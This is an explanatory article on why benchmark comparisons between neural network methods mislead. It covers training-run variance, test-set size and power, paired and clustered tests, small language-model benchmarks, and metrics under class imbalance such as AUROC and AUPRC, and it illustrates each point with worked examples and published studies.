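# Why comparisons between neural network methods mislead: statistical noise, hyperparameter tuning and training randomness

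## What is being compared when two methods are compared

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. Training adjusts its weights, a large set of numbers, in small steps until the network's outputs fit the examples. Researchers usually argue for a new way of building or training networks by showing that it scores higher than an existing method, the baseline, on a benchmark. A benchmark is a shared task with a shared measure of success. The gap between the two scores is often small, and whether it reflects a real difference between the methods depends on how the scores were produced.

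In an invented example, a researcher trains one network with a new method, A, and another with the baseline, B, to sort images into categories. Of 1,000 test images, the network from A gets 920 right (92.0%) and the network from B gets 910 right (91.0%), so the researcher reports that A beats B by one percentage point. Each score comes from a single run, meaning one training from start to finish.

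*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026), which covers attempts to predict where code contains bugs, found that the most common design was a single replication, used in 26 studies. Only 46 of 101 studies used a significance test.

### From data to score

"Method" here means the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the training algorithm, the handling of the data and the procedure for choosing settings, taken together. A run of the method produces one trained model. There are five steps from the method to a score, and each is affected by chance or by the researchers' choices.

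The researcher's images are a sample from a much larger population of possible images. A different sample would have produced a slightly different network and a slightly different test. Some labels will also be wrong. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, listed four sources of variation that a sound comparison has to handle: the selection of the test data, the selection of the training data, randomness inside the learning algorithm and mislabelled data.

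Most of the images then go into a training set, some into a validation set for making choices, and 1,000 into a test set for the final score. The assignment is usually random, so the number of hard images in the test set depends on chance. The score is a fair estimate of performance on unseen images only if the test data are independent of the model, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) states explicitly. This condition fails if a test image is also used in training.

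Then the researcher tunes each method's hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. The researcher tries several settings and keeps the one with the best validation score. The researcher also chooses how many settings to try (the tuning budget) and over what range, and if the search picks settings at random, the result depends partly on chance. The budgets for the two methods can differ. For example, the researcher may try forty settings for A and copy B's from an old paper.

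*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) counts tuning as part of the learning procedure, provided that it uses only data reserved for training. On that view, B tuned with forty tries and B run with borrowed settings are different methods, and a result about one need not hold for the other.

Training starts from a seed, a number that fixes the program's random draws. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training images and any random cropping or flipping of them. The same recipe with a different seed produces a different network, with a different score.

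Finally, the software runs each network on the test images and counts the correct labels. By then the researcher has chosen the measure of success, and perhaps the point in training from which to take the weights. Large language models add another source of randomness, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. This is generation noise, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls prediction noise.

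A and B each went through these steps once. In the formal model from *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021), each score is a single draw of a random variable, so 92.0% is one of many values method A could have produced.

### Three questions behind one gap

A reader can take the one-point gap as an answer to several questions, and the noise that matters is different for each.

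The model trained with method A is better on these 1,000 images, because it labels ten more of them correctly than the other model. This result is certain if both networks always give the same label to the same image. With a language model, a second pass over the same questions would give a slightly different count because of generation noise. Few people care about a fixed list of questions for its own sake, though Wang gives some exceptions, such as a driving test whose questions are public, or a set of important open problems.

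One question is which trained model will do better on new images. Dietterich gives the example of a company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells. The company puts one trained classifier into the instrument and wants it to be accurate on the cells of future patients. The company does not care whether the training run was lucky, because it is selling the classifier that run produced. It does need to account for test-set noise, the variation in a score that arises because the test set is one finite sample of possible examples.

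In an example from Wang, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, its score would typically change by about 5 on another 100 questions of the same kind, so a lead of 2 is little evidence that the second model is better.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes explicit statistical models for language models' test results. According to *New Report*, the announcement of that work by NIST, the US standards institute, the paper distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider universe of similar questions. The distinction matters in practice because some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy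 but not in generalized accuracy.

A researcher may want to know which method produces better models on average. Dietterich's example is an email program that learns to filter junk mail from the messages each user flags. The vendor ships a learning algorithm that will train on different data for each user, so one good filter is weak evidence that the algorithm is good. Research papers nearly always address this question, because a claim that "A beats B" is advice to use method A next time. Eve and colleagues accordingly define the target as the expected performance over new training sets and new random draws. Test-set noise still matters, but so does training noise, which is the variation between runs of the same method that differ only in their random draws.

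A test that finds one trained model better than another does not establish that the method behind it is better. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured how often such a test finds a difference when the methods are identical. They took one network design for labelling words in sentences (marking names of people and places, for instance) and trained it 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, changing only the random numbers. They divided the trained models into two groups, as if two methods had produced them, and compared single models across the groups with a standard significance test. The test calculates how rarely a gap this large would appear if the two models were equally good. At the usual threshold, it should report a difference between identical methods at most 5% of the time, but it did so in 11% to 34% of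 cases, depending on the task.

The test was valid, but it only checks whether one trained model is better than another on new data. Two runs of the same recipe can produce models that differ in this way, so it is a mistake to attribute the difference to the recipe from the test alone.

A still broader question is whether a method is better across many datasets. This requires different statistics, because an average over datasets can confuse a method's strength with the ease of the tasks it was tested on. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) addresses this by fitting a model in which each dataset has its own baseline level.

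### The basic statistics, with ten runs

Suppose the researcher in the invented case now trains each method four more times with new seeds, keeping the same tuned settings and the same 1,000 test images. The scores, in per cent, with the original runs first:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 92.0 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| Method B | 91.0 | 91.5 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 90.9 | 91.3 |

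The averages differ by 0.3 points. The original run of A was its best of five, and the original run of B was its second worst.

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical run lies from the average. For A, the squared distances of the runs from the average of 91.6 add up to 0.50. Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 0.125, and the square root of that is 0.35 points. For B, the standard deviation is 0.37 points. *A Beginner's Guide to Uncertainty of Measurement* (Bell, 1999) gives the rule of thumb that about two thirds of readings fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. A spread of this size is realistic. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained three image networks on three datasets, with 50 runs for each pairing, and found standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.69 points.

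The standard error describes the uncertainty of an average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so for A it is 0.35/√5, or 0.16 points. More runs make the average more precise without making single runs any less scattered, and halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Readers of charts need to know which of the two an error bar shows, because with five runs the standard error is less than half the standard deviation. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, complains that many authors print the smaller figure to make their data look less variable.

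The gap between the two averages also has a standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 0.23 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the gap, here from −0.2 to 0.8 points. The interval includes zero, so these runs are compatible with no difference between the methods. But they are equally compatible with a lead of 0.6 points for A, so they don't show that the methods are equal.

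The "95%" is easy to misread. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that 95% of intervals built by the same procedure over many experiments would contain the true value, if every assumption behind them held. The figure is not the probability that a particular interval contains the true value, since that interval either does or does not.

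A false positive is a reported difference where none exists. When two methods don't differ and the test's assumptions hold, a test with a 5% threshold gives a false positive in about one of every twenty uses, averaged over many uses. The chance that a particular significant result is wrong can be different, because it also depends on how often researchers test methods that really do differ.

Power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real difference of a given size. If A were truly 0.3 points better than B and runs varied as much as they do in the table, five runs of each method would give a significant result only about one time in five. Getting one four times in five would take about two dozen runs of each. An experiment with low power can easily miss a real improvement, so a null result from it is weak evidence against the new method.

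### Noise and bias

The gap that a researcher observes is a sum:

observed gap = real difference + test-set noise + training noise + generation noise + bias

The ten runs show roughly how much training noise contributed to the researcher's result. If the five-run averages were exact, the original run of A scored 0.4 points above its average and the original run of B scored 0.3 points below its average. Training noise would then account for 0.7 points of the reported one-point difference, and the difference between the averages would account for the other 0.3. Generation noise is zero here, because these networks always give the same label to the same image.

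Noise from independent sources partly cancels, so the standard deviations do not simply add. The rule in Bell's guide is to square them, add the squares and take the square root. Standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.4 points, for example, combine to about 1.0, not 1.3. Because the larger source contributes most of the total, reducing the smaller one helps little.

Noise moves a result up or down at random, and averaging over more data or more runs shrinks it. Bias pushes the result the same way every time. If B's settings came from an old paper and suit these images badly, every run of B will score too low, and a thousand runs will give a very precise estimate of how B performs with bad settings. Bell notes that when the same influence affects every reading of a physical instrument, repeating the measurement gives no extra information, and the person measuring may not notice anything wrong. Tuning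 B as carefully as A removes the bias caused by its poor settings.

Selective reporting has a similar effect. A researcher who trains A five times and reports only the highest score, 92.0, turns training noise into a bias in A's favour. A significance test on that score does not correct this bias because, as Greenland and colleagues point out, such tests assume that nobody picked the result for its size.

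Whether an error averages away also depends on what the researcher repeats. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, notes that a random component of error in one measurement can become systematic in another that uses the first result as an input. The same thing happens with test sets. The researcher drew the 1,000 images at random, but only once, and scored all ten runs on them. If those images happen to favour A, running more seeds will not remove the advantage. The interval from −0.2 to 0.8 therefore covers only training noise. An interval for performance on new images would also have to account for the choice of test images.

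## How the size of the test set limits what a comparison can show

### The standard error of an accuracy

A researcher can estimate how much the choice of test images matters from a single run of each method. Suppose the network from A would label a proportion p of all possible images correctly. Each image scores 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, so the average score is p. A right label lies 1 − p above that average and a wrong one lies p below it. The average squared distance, or variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Accuracy is the average of n such scores. If the images are independent draws, averaging divides the variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error:

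standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Since p is unknown, the researcher uses the observed accuracy instead. For A, with 92.0% on 1,000 images, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08/1,000), or 0.86 points. For B it is 0.90 points. The standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or 1.25 points. The reported lead of one point is therefore 0.8 standard errors from zero (z = 0.8). Two equally good networks would show a gap at least that large about four times in ten.

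Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many test images. By this calculation, the researcher would need about 6,000 images for a one-point gap to reach the usual 5% threshold (z = 1.96).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same formula for language models' right-or-wrong answers. The resulting interval is meant to cover a model's accuracy on new questions of the same kind. NIST points out that the interval is too wide for accuracy on only the fixed list of questions in the test.

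### Comparing two networks on the same images

The figure of 1.25 points would be right if each network had been tested on its own 1,000 images, but both labelled the same ones. Some images are hard for almost any network, so a test set with many of them lowers both scores without changing the gap much. A paired comparison accounts for this by comparing the two networks image by image.

For one image, let a and b be the distances of the two networks' scores from their own averages. The squared distance for the difference is (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab. Averaging over images turns the first two terms into the two variances, and the average of ab is the covariance, which is positive when the networks tend to succeed and fail on the same images. So

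Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

To use this, the researcher has to go back to the individual images and count:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 885 | 35 |
| A wrong | 25 | 55 |

The covariance is the share of images that both models get right minus the share expected if their successes were independent, or 0.885 − 0.92 × 0.91 = 0.0478. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the two variances gives the variance of the difference on one image, 0.0736 + 0.0819 − 0.0956, or about 0.060, compared with 0.156 in the unpaired calculation. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.77 percentage points, and z rises from 0.8 to 1.3.

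McNemar's test gets there by a shorter route. The 940 images on which both networks are right or both are wrong carry no information about which is better, so the test ignores them and looks at the 60 disagreements. If the networks were equally good, each disagreement would favour A or B like the toss of a fair coin. Sixty tosses give 30 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √60/2, or 3.9, so 35 heads is 1.3 standard deviations too many. With b for the images only A gets right and c for those only B gets right, the formula is

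z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = (35 − 25)/√60 ≈ 1.3

Equally good networks would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. With ten times as many images and the same proportions, the test set has 10,000 images, 350 that only A gets right and 250 that only B gets right. The accuracies are still 92.0% and 91.0%, but A's lead in images is ten times larger while the noise is only √10 times larger, so z rises to 100/√600, or 4.1. Equally good networks would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in 20,000 tries.

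Whether a gap is statistically significant depends on how many images the two models disagree on, as well as on the size of the gap and of the test set. On the original 1,000 images, disagreements split 10 to 0 would also give a one-point gap, with z = 3.2, while a split of 90 to 80 would give the same gap with z = 0.8. A reader given only the two accuracies cannot tell these cases apart, which is why Miller wants authors to publish the standard error of the paired difference and the correlation between the two models' scores.

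Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated how many questions a comparison needs for 80% power. Across 40 comparisons between five open language models, pairing the models' results on each question cut the number needed by a median factor of 2.15. On the leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, the models ranked seventh and eighth were only 0.9 points apart, but about 4,600 questions would be enough to separate them because they got mostly the same questions right. The models ranked fifth and sixth were 1.9 points apart, but separating them would take about 5,800 questions because they agreed much less.

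McNemar's formula relies on a normal approximation, and textbooks often advise using exact binomial probabilities when the data are few. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test over 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact version was more cautious than it needed to be. Its false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, although 5% was allowed, and it missed more real differences as a result. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the networks were equally good). Its false positive rate never exceeded 5%, and it detected real differences nearly as often as the simple formula. For 35 against 25, the exact p-value is 0.25 and the mid-p value is 0.20, so both versions lead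 to the same conclusion. The choice of version can matter when the p-value is close to 0.05. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions had p = 0.049 by the simple formula and p = 0.054 by the exact one.

### Power on a test set

The 5% threshold limits false positives but not the chance of missing a real improvement. Suppose the network from A is one point better on the whole population of images, and the two networks disagree on 6% of them. With 1,000 test images, the observed gap has a mean of 1.0 points and a standard error of 0.77, and it has to exceed about 1.5 points to be significant. Only about one test set in four would produce a gap that large, so the power is 25%.

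For 80% power, the conventional target, the true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, and another 0.84 so that four fifths of the results land beyond it. Solving for the number of images gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(A − B)/gap²

which here is 7.85 × 0.060/0.01², or about 4,700 images. A true gap of half a point would take four times as many. Miller gives a general version with extra terms for generation noise, which a language model's evaluator can also reduce by sampling several answers to each question.

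Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, applied this reasoning to GLUE, at that time the standard set of language-understanding tasks. They collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers and used the predictions of ten strong models to estimate how often two such models agree. From that they worked out the smallest gap over the best model of May 2020 that each test set could detect with 80% power. Some of their results, in percentage points:

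| Task | Test examples | Smallest detectable gap | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain was well below what could be reliably detected. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the reported comparisons had adequate power, and most of the papers had not reported a significance test. The 46% is rough because it comes from regressions that predict the size of the gain and the agreement between models. They suggested no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

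Kotawala's more recent count gives similar-looking results, but its criterion is stricter than an ordinary significance test. A pair counts as resolved only if z is at least 2.8, the value at which the benchmark would have 80% power to detect a gap of the size observed. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of two points or less. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the MMLU-Pro top ten were also unresolved. Some unresolved pairs can still pass an ordinary significance test, including the pair with p = 0.049, for which the benchmark had about half the questions needed for 80% power.

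Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. If 20 of 100 comparisons involve a real one-point difference and the other 80 involve none, tests with 25% power and a 5% significance threshold would find 5 real differences and 4 false ones, so nearly half of the announced improvements would be wrong. At 80% power, the tests would find 16 real differences and still 4 false ones, so a fifth would be wrong.

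### Why significant results from weak experiments exaggerate

In the earlier example of 1,000 images and a true lead of one point, a result is significant only if the observed gap is above 1.5 points, so every significant result in A's favour overstates the lead by at least half. The significant gaps average about 2 points, twice the true lead. The test works as designed, but a researcher who looks only at significant results has selected the test sets on which A's lead happened to be larger than its true value.

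The distortion gets worse as power falls. If the true lead were 0.3 points, the difference between the five-run averages earlier, power would be about 7%. A significant gap would overstate the lead about sixfold, and one in seven significant gaps would favour B. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a 2014 simulation by the statisticians Gelman and Carlin with 6% power, in which significant results exaggerated the effect by a factor of 9.7 and 24% of them had the wrong sign. When power is below 50%, the confidence intervals around significant results also contain the true value less often than they should, according to *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020).

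Adding test examples increases statistical power and reduces how much significant results overstate a difference. Card and colleagues consider two models that agree on 90% of examples and truly differ by two percentage points. With 500 examples, power is about 25% and a significant result overstates the difference by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 examples, power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1.

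An inflated gap also leads researchers to make the next experiment too small. A researcher who thinks one method leads by two points would calculate that about 1,200 test images are enough to confirm it. If the true lead is one point, an experiment of that size will probably fail to detect it, and the result will look like evidence that there is no lead.

It is harder to establish how much exaggeration has distorted published results. If papers reported only significant gaps, small experiments should show larger gaps than big ones. Card and colleagues looked for this pattern in 117 comparisons based on human ratings, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. They found a weak trend in the expected direction, but it was not statistically significant.

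### Questions that come in groups

All these calculations assume that the test examples are independent, but in many test sets they are not. A reading test may ask twenty questions about one passage, and an image set may contain ten frames from each video. A network that fails on one frame will probably fail on the next, so the second frame adds little information.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this. For every pair of questions in the same group, the calculation multiplies one question's distance from the average score by the other's. It then adds up these products, divides the total by n², and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. Questions that tend to go right or wrong together give positive products, which make the standard error larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the standard error for an Anthropic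 model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

For groups of equal size there is a simple approximation, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Correlation within groups multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of test examples per group and ρ is the correlation between two examples from the same group. If the 1,000 images were ten frames from each of 100 videos, and the difference between A and B had a correlation of 0.3 between frames of the same video, the factor would be 3.7. The images would then give only as much precision as 270 independent ones, and the standard error of the gap would rise from 0.77 points to about 1.5.

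Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, where each template yields many versions of one school arithmetic problem with different details. The standard deviation of the score was 2.65 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.24 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. With ten templates, the usual 95% intervals were as narrow as with 100 and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

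Clustered methods need a fair number of groups. The 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software repositories. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from two repositories and resampled whole repositories to estimate the uncertainty, the 95% intervals contained the true value 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because every resample was identical. Taking ρ from other models' earlier results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly restored coverage to about 95%.

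It isn't always obvious what counts as a group. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as groups, the number of unresolved pairs rose from four of nine to six. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, and separating them had seemed to need only 432 questions. But their gap was concentrated in certain subjects. Although ρ was only 0.036, the groups averaged about 860 questions, so the design effect was 31 and the comparison needed more than 13,000 questions. Grouping by difficulty instead left all nine pairs unresolved. Qiu's work on a mathematics test suggests caution, because the design-effect formula fits whenever some grouping explains part of the variation, even if the groups are a fixed mix of topics and levels. If a new version of MMLU-Pro would cover the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, the differences between subjects are not sampling noise, and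 the lower count is more relevant. The correction is right for groups that a new test would sample again, such as passages, videos or templates.

### Benchmarks with a few dozen questions

Specialised tests for language models are often very small because experts have to write and check every question. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, cite one with 15 competition problems and another with 75 machine-learning competitions. They argue against using the standard interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, on tests this small. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve, but a few dozen right-or-wrong answers may be too few for this to hold.

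If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the standard error formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives zero. The interval then runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the model is always right. If the model misses one question, the interval extends above 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 test results to check how often each kind of interval contains the true accuracy. They drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 100% and generated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each. The standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time on 100-question tests and less often on smaller ones. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the observed answers many times, also fell short of 95%. When every answer is right, all the redraws are identical, so the bootstrap estimates no uncertainty.

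They recommend two replacements for the standard interval around a single accuracy. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, using the standard error calculated from that true accuracy rather than from the observed score. The Bayesian alternative starts with every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely and updates on the answers, which gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong). For 20 right answers out of 20, both give a lower limit of about 84%. For 920 right out of 1,000, the Wilson interval runs from 90.2% to 93.5% and the standard one from 90.3% to 93.7%, so the researcher with the image classifiers can use the standard interval.

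For grouped questions, only the Bayesian model that represented the groups had the right coverage on small tests. For two models on the same questions, all the non-Bayesian intervals had coverage well below the target. In that case, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that represents the pairing, since it can give narrower intervals, but they consider one that ignores the pairing a reasonable and simpler alternative. The main simulations give the Bayesian methods an advantage, because a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage by construction when the simulated accuracies follow the distribution it assumes. Even when the assumptions were mismatched, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones. Bowyer and colleagues set no minimum number of questions for the standard interval, because it depends on the case. Miller recommends the standard formula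 for tests with many questions, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

On a small test set, an interval that accurately reflects the uncertainty is usually wide. Statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty can narrow it somewhat, as NIST found with 22 language models, but they require more assumptions about the data.

### What more test examples cannot fix

With ten million test images, the researcher would know almost exactly how much better this network from A is than this network from B, but would still have only one run of each method. The test on 10,000 images that gave z = 4.1 has the same limitation. A significant difference between two runs doesn't establish that one method is better, since Reimers and Gurevych found such differences even between runs of the same method. Card and colleagues restricted their analysis to claims about trained models,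 partly because papers reported too little about the variation between training runs.

A large test set also doesn't correct for unequal tuning, and can make it more misleading. Suppose the two methods are equally good when tuned with the same care, but B's borrowed settings lower its accuracy by one percentage point. With 1,000 test images, McNemar's test will usually not detect this difference, but with 10,000 it will almost always show a significant lead for A. The calculation is correct, but the researcher will read the result as evidence that A is the better method, when it is evidence about the settings. A large test set also doesn't remove the bias from using that same set to choose among many models.

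The result of a comparison also depends on the mix of examples in the test set. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues argue in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that the prompts in a benchmark are generally not a random sample from any real use, and that the relevant mix differs from one use to another. Suppose A's network is three points better than B's on daytime photographs and three points worse on night-time ones. A's network will lead by one point on a test set with two daytime photographs for every night-time one. But the networks are equally good for a user whose photographs are split evenly between day and night, and B's is better for a user who works mainly at night. A larger test set with the same two-to-one mix would only measure the one-point lead more precisely.

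## Class imbalance and metrics that rest on few examples

The class that matters most is often rare, as with tumours in scans, fraudulent card payments and attacks in network traffic. This is called class imbalance, and the rare class is called the minority class. Imbalance makes some common metrics nearly useless. The useful ones are based on less evidence, because they depend mainly on the few minority-class examples.

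### Twenty positives in a thousand scans

Suppose the researcher now compares methods A and B on scans for a rare disease. Of 1,000 test scans, 20 show the disease (the positives). A program that always answers "negative" is right on 980 of them, so its accuracy is 98%. The network from A produces these results:

| | Flagged as positive | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 positives | 16 | 4 |
| 980 negatives | 49 | 931 |

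Its accuracy is 94.7%, lower than a program that never finds a case. In *Restoring balance*, Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024) derived the same effect mathematically for a simple linear classifier. When the test data were as imbalanced as the training data, accuracy was highest at the most severe imbalance, where the classifier did no better than chance on the minority class.

Recall is the share of the positives that the network flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged scans that really are positive, here 16 of 65, or 25%. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

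F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall) = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

TP stands for true positives (16), FP for false positives (49) and FN for false negatives, the positives that the network missed (4). A's F1 is 38%. The program that always answers "negative" has a recall of zero, and the second form of the formula gives it an F1 of zero too.

The network from B finds 14 of the 20 positives, so its recall is 70%. A's ten-point lead comes from two scans. The 95% Wilson intervals run from 58% to 92% for A and from 48% to 85% for B. The intervals are wide because recall depends only on the positives, so the sample size is 20, not 1,000.

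Since both networks saw the same scans, the researcher can also count the scans on which they disagree. The most favourable case for A is that it found all 14 of the positives that B found and two more. McNemar's mid-p value for this 2 to 0 split is 0.25. With 20 positives, A would need to find at least five more than B, a lead of 25 points in recall, for the difference to be significant.

Adding negatives to the test set does not help detect a difference in recall. If A's true lead in recall were ten points and the networks gave different predictions for a fifth of the positives, detecting that lead with 80% power would take about 150 positives. If 2% of scans are positive, the test set would need about 7,500 scans.

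Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, shows both effects of imbalance. It gives the program that always answers "negative" only 50%, and A's network 87.5%. But the 20 positives count for half the score, so the standard error for A is 4.5 points, compared with 0.7 points for plain accuracy. The same happens with more than two classes. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) fitted smooth distributions to the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 medical classification tasks and drew thousands of artificial test sets from them. They found that confidence intervals need more examples to be reliable when a metric is macro-averaged, meaning that every class counts equally however few examples it has.

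Some research on imbalance itself uses test sets with even fewer positives. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (Haluška, Brabec and Komárek, 2023) used 23 datasets, two of which had only 23 minority examples each. It held out a quarter of each dataset for testing, which leaves about six positives in those two test sets, so one more detection raises recall by about 17 percentage points.

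### Why precision depends on prevalence

Prevalence is the share of positives in the data. If π is the prevalence and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that the network flags, then

precision = π × recall/(π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

A network with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has 95% precision on a test set that is half positive. On a test set with 2% positives, its precision is 27%, because 1,000 examples yield 18 true positives and 49 false positives. To reach 90% precision on the second test set with the same recall, the network would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%.

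Precision and F1 are not comparable between test sets with different shares of positives. A researcher who copies one network's precision from a paper with a balanced test set and measures another's at the natural prevalence will see a large gap even if the networks are equally good. Adding positives to a test set is still sensible because it makes recall more certain, but the researcher then has to recalculate precision for the prevalence in real use.

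Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, describe a competition that took this approach to detecting early neoplasia, abnormal growth that can become cancer, in images of the oesophagus. The hidden test set had 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it, a ratio of about seven to one. For scoring, the organisers drew 1,000 random samples that kept all the normal images but only one positive for every hundred of them, close to the ratio in routine checks. They measured precision at the threshold where a system finds 90% of the positives. Several of the 11 teams separated the two classes well overall, but most had low precision. By the formula above, a false positive rate of 5% would give a precision of only 15% at that ratio.

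### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

Networks usually give each scan a score, and the user flags every scan above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but produces more false positives. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is AUPRC. Researchers often calculate AUPRC as average precision, which is the mean of the precision at each positive in the ranking. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is 0.02 for the 1,000 scans.

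Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued for using precision-recall curves on imbalanced data in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. In their simulation, a classifier scored 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. The ROC curve was the same in both cases. At one point on it, the classifier had 500 true positives in both cases, but false positives rose from 160 in the balanced case to 1,600 in the imbalanced one, so precision fell from about 75% to 25%. They also built two classifiers with an AUROC of 0.8, and the one that placed more positives at the very top of its ranking had a higher AUPRC.

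They then tested programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, a type of small RNA molecule. The original test set had 819 positives among 11,879 candidates, and a new one from a worm genome had 111 among 13,555. Results for three of the five programs:

| Program | AUROC, original | AUPRC, original | AUROC, worm | AUPRC, worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.945 | 0.772 | 0.106 |
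| miPred | 0.991 | 0.976 | 0.707 | 0.024 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.559 | 0.886 | 0.054 |

AUROC and AUPRC rank different methods first on both test sets. On the worm genome, RNAmicro's AUROC of 0.886 looks good, but its AUPRC shows that most of its positive predictions would be false.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that AUPRC is the better metric for comparing models on imbalanced data. They prove that the two areas can be written in nearly the same form:

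AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t)/flagged(t)]

Both averages are taken over the positives, with t set to each positive's score in turn. The term flagged(t) is the share of all examples that score above t. Near the top of the ranking, flagged(t) is small, so dividing by it gives false positives there more weight.

In the example of the 1,000 scans, AUPRC gains far more from correcting a mistake at the top of the ranking than one lower down. If the top-ranked scan is negative and the next one is positive, swapping them raises the precision at that positive from 1/2 to 1, which raises AUPRC by 0.5/20, or 0.025. Moving the sixteenth positive from rank 201 to rank 200 raises AUPRC by only 0.00002. AUROC rises by 0.00005 in both cases. Correcting the higher of two such mistakes raises AUPRC more when precision falls steadily down the ranking, as it usually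 does. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that this always holds, but there are exceptions. If a ranking consists of ten negatives, eleven positives, a negative and a positive, in that order, correcting the lower mistake raises average precision more.

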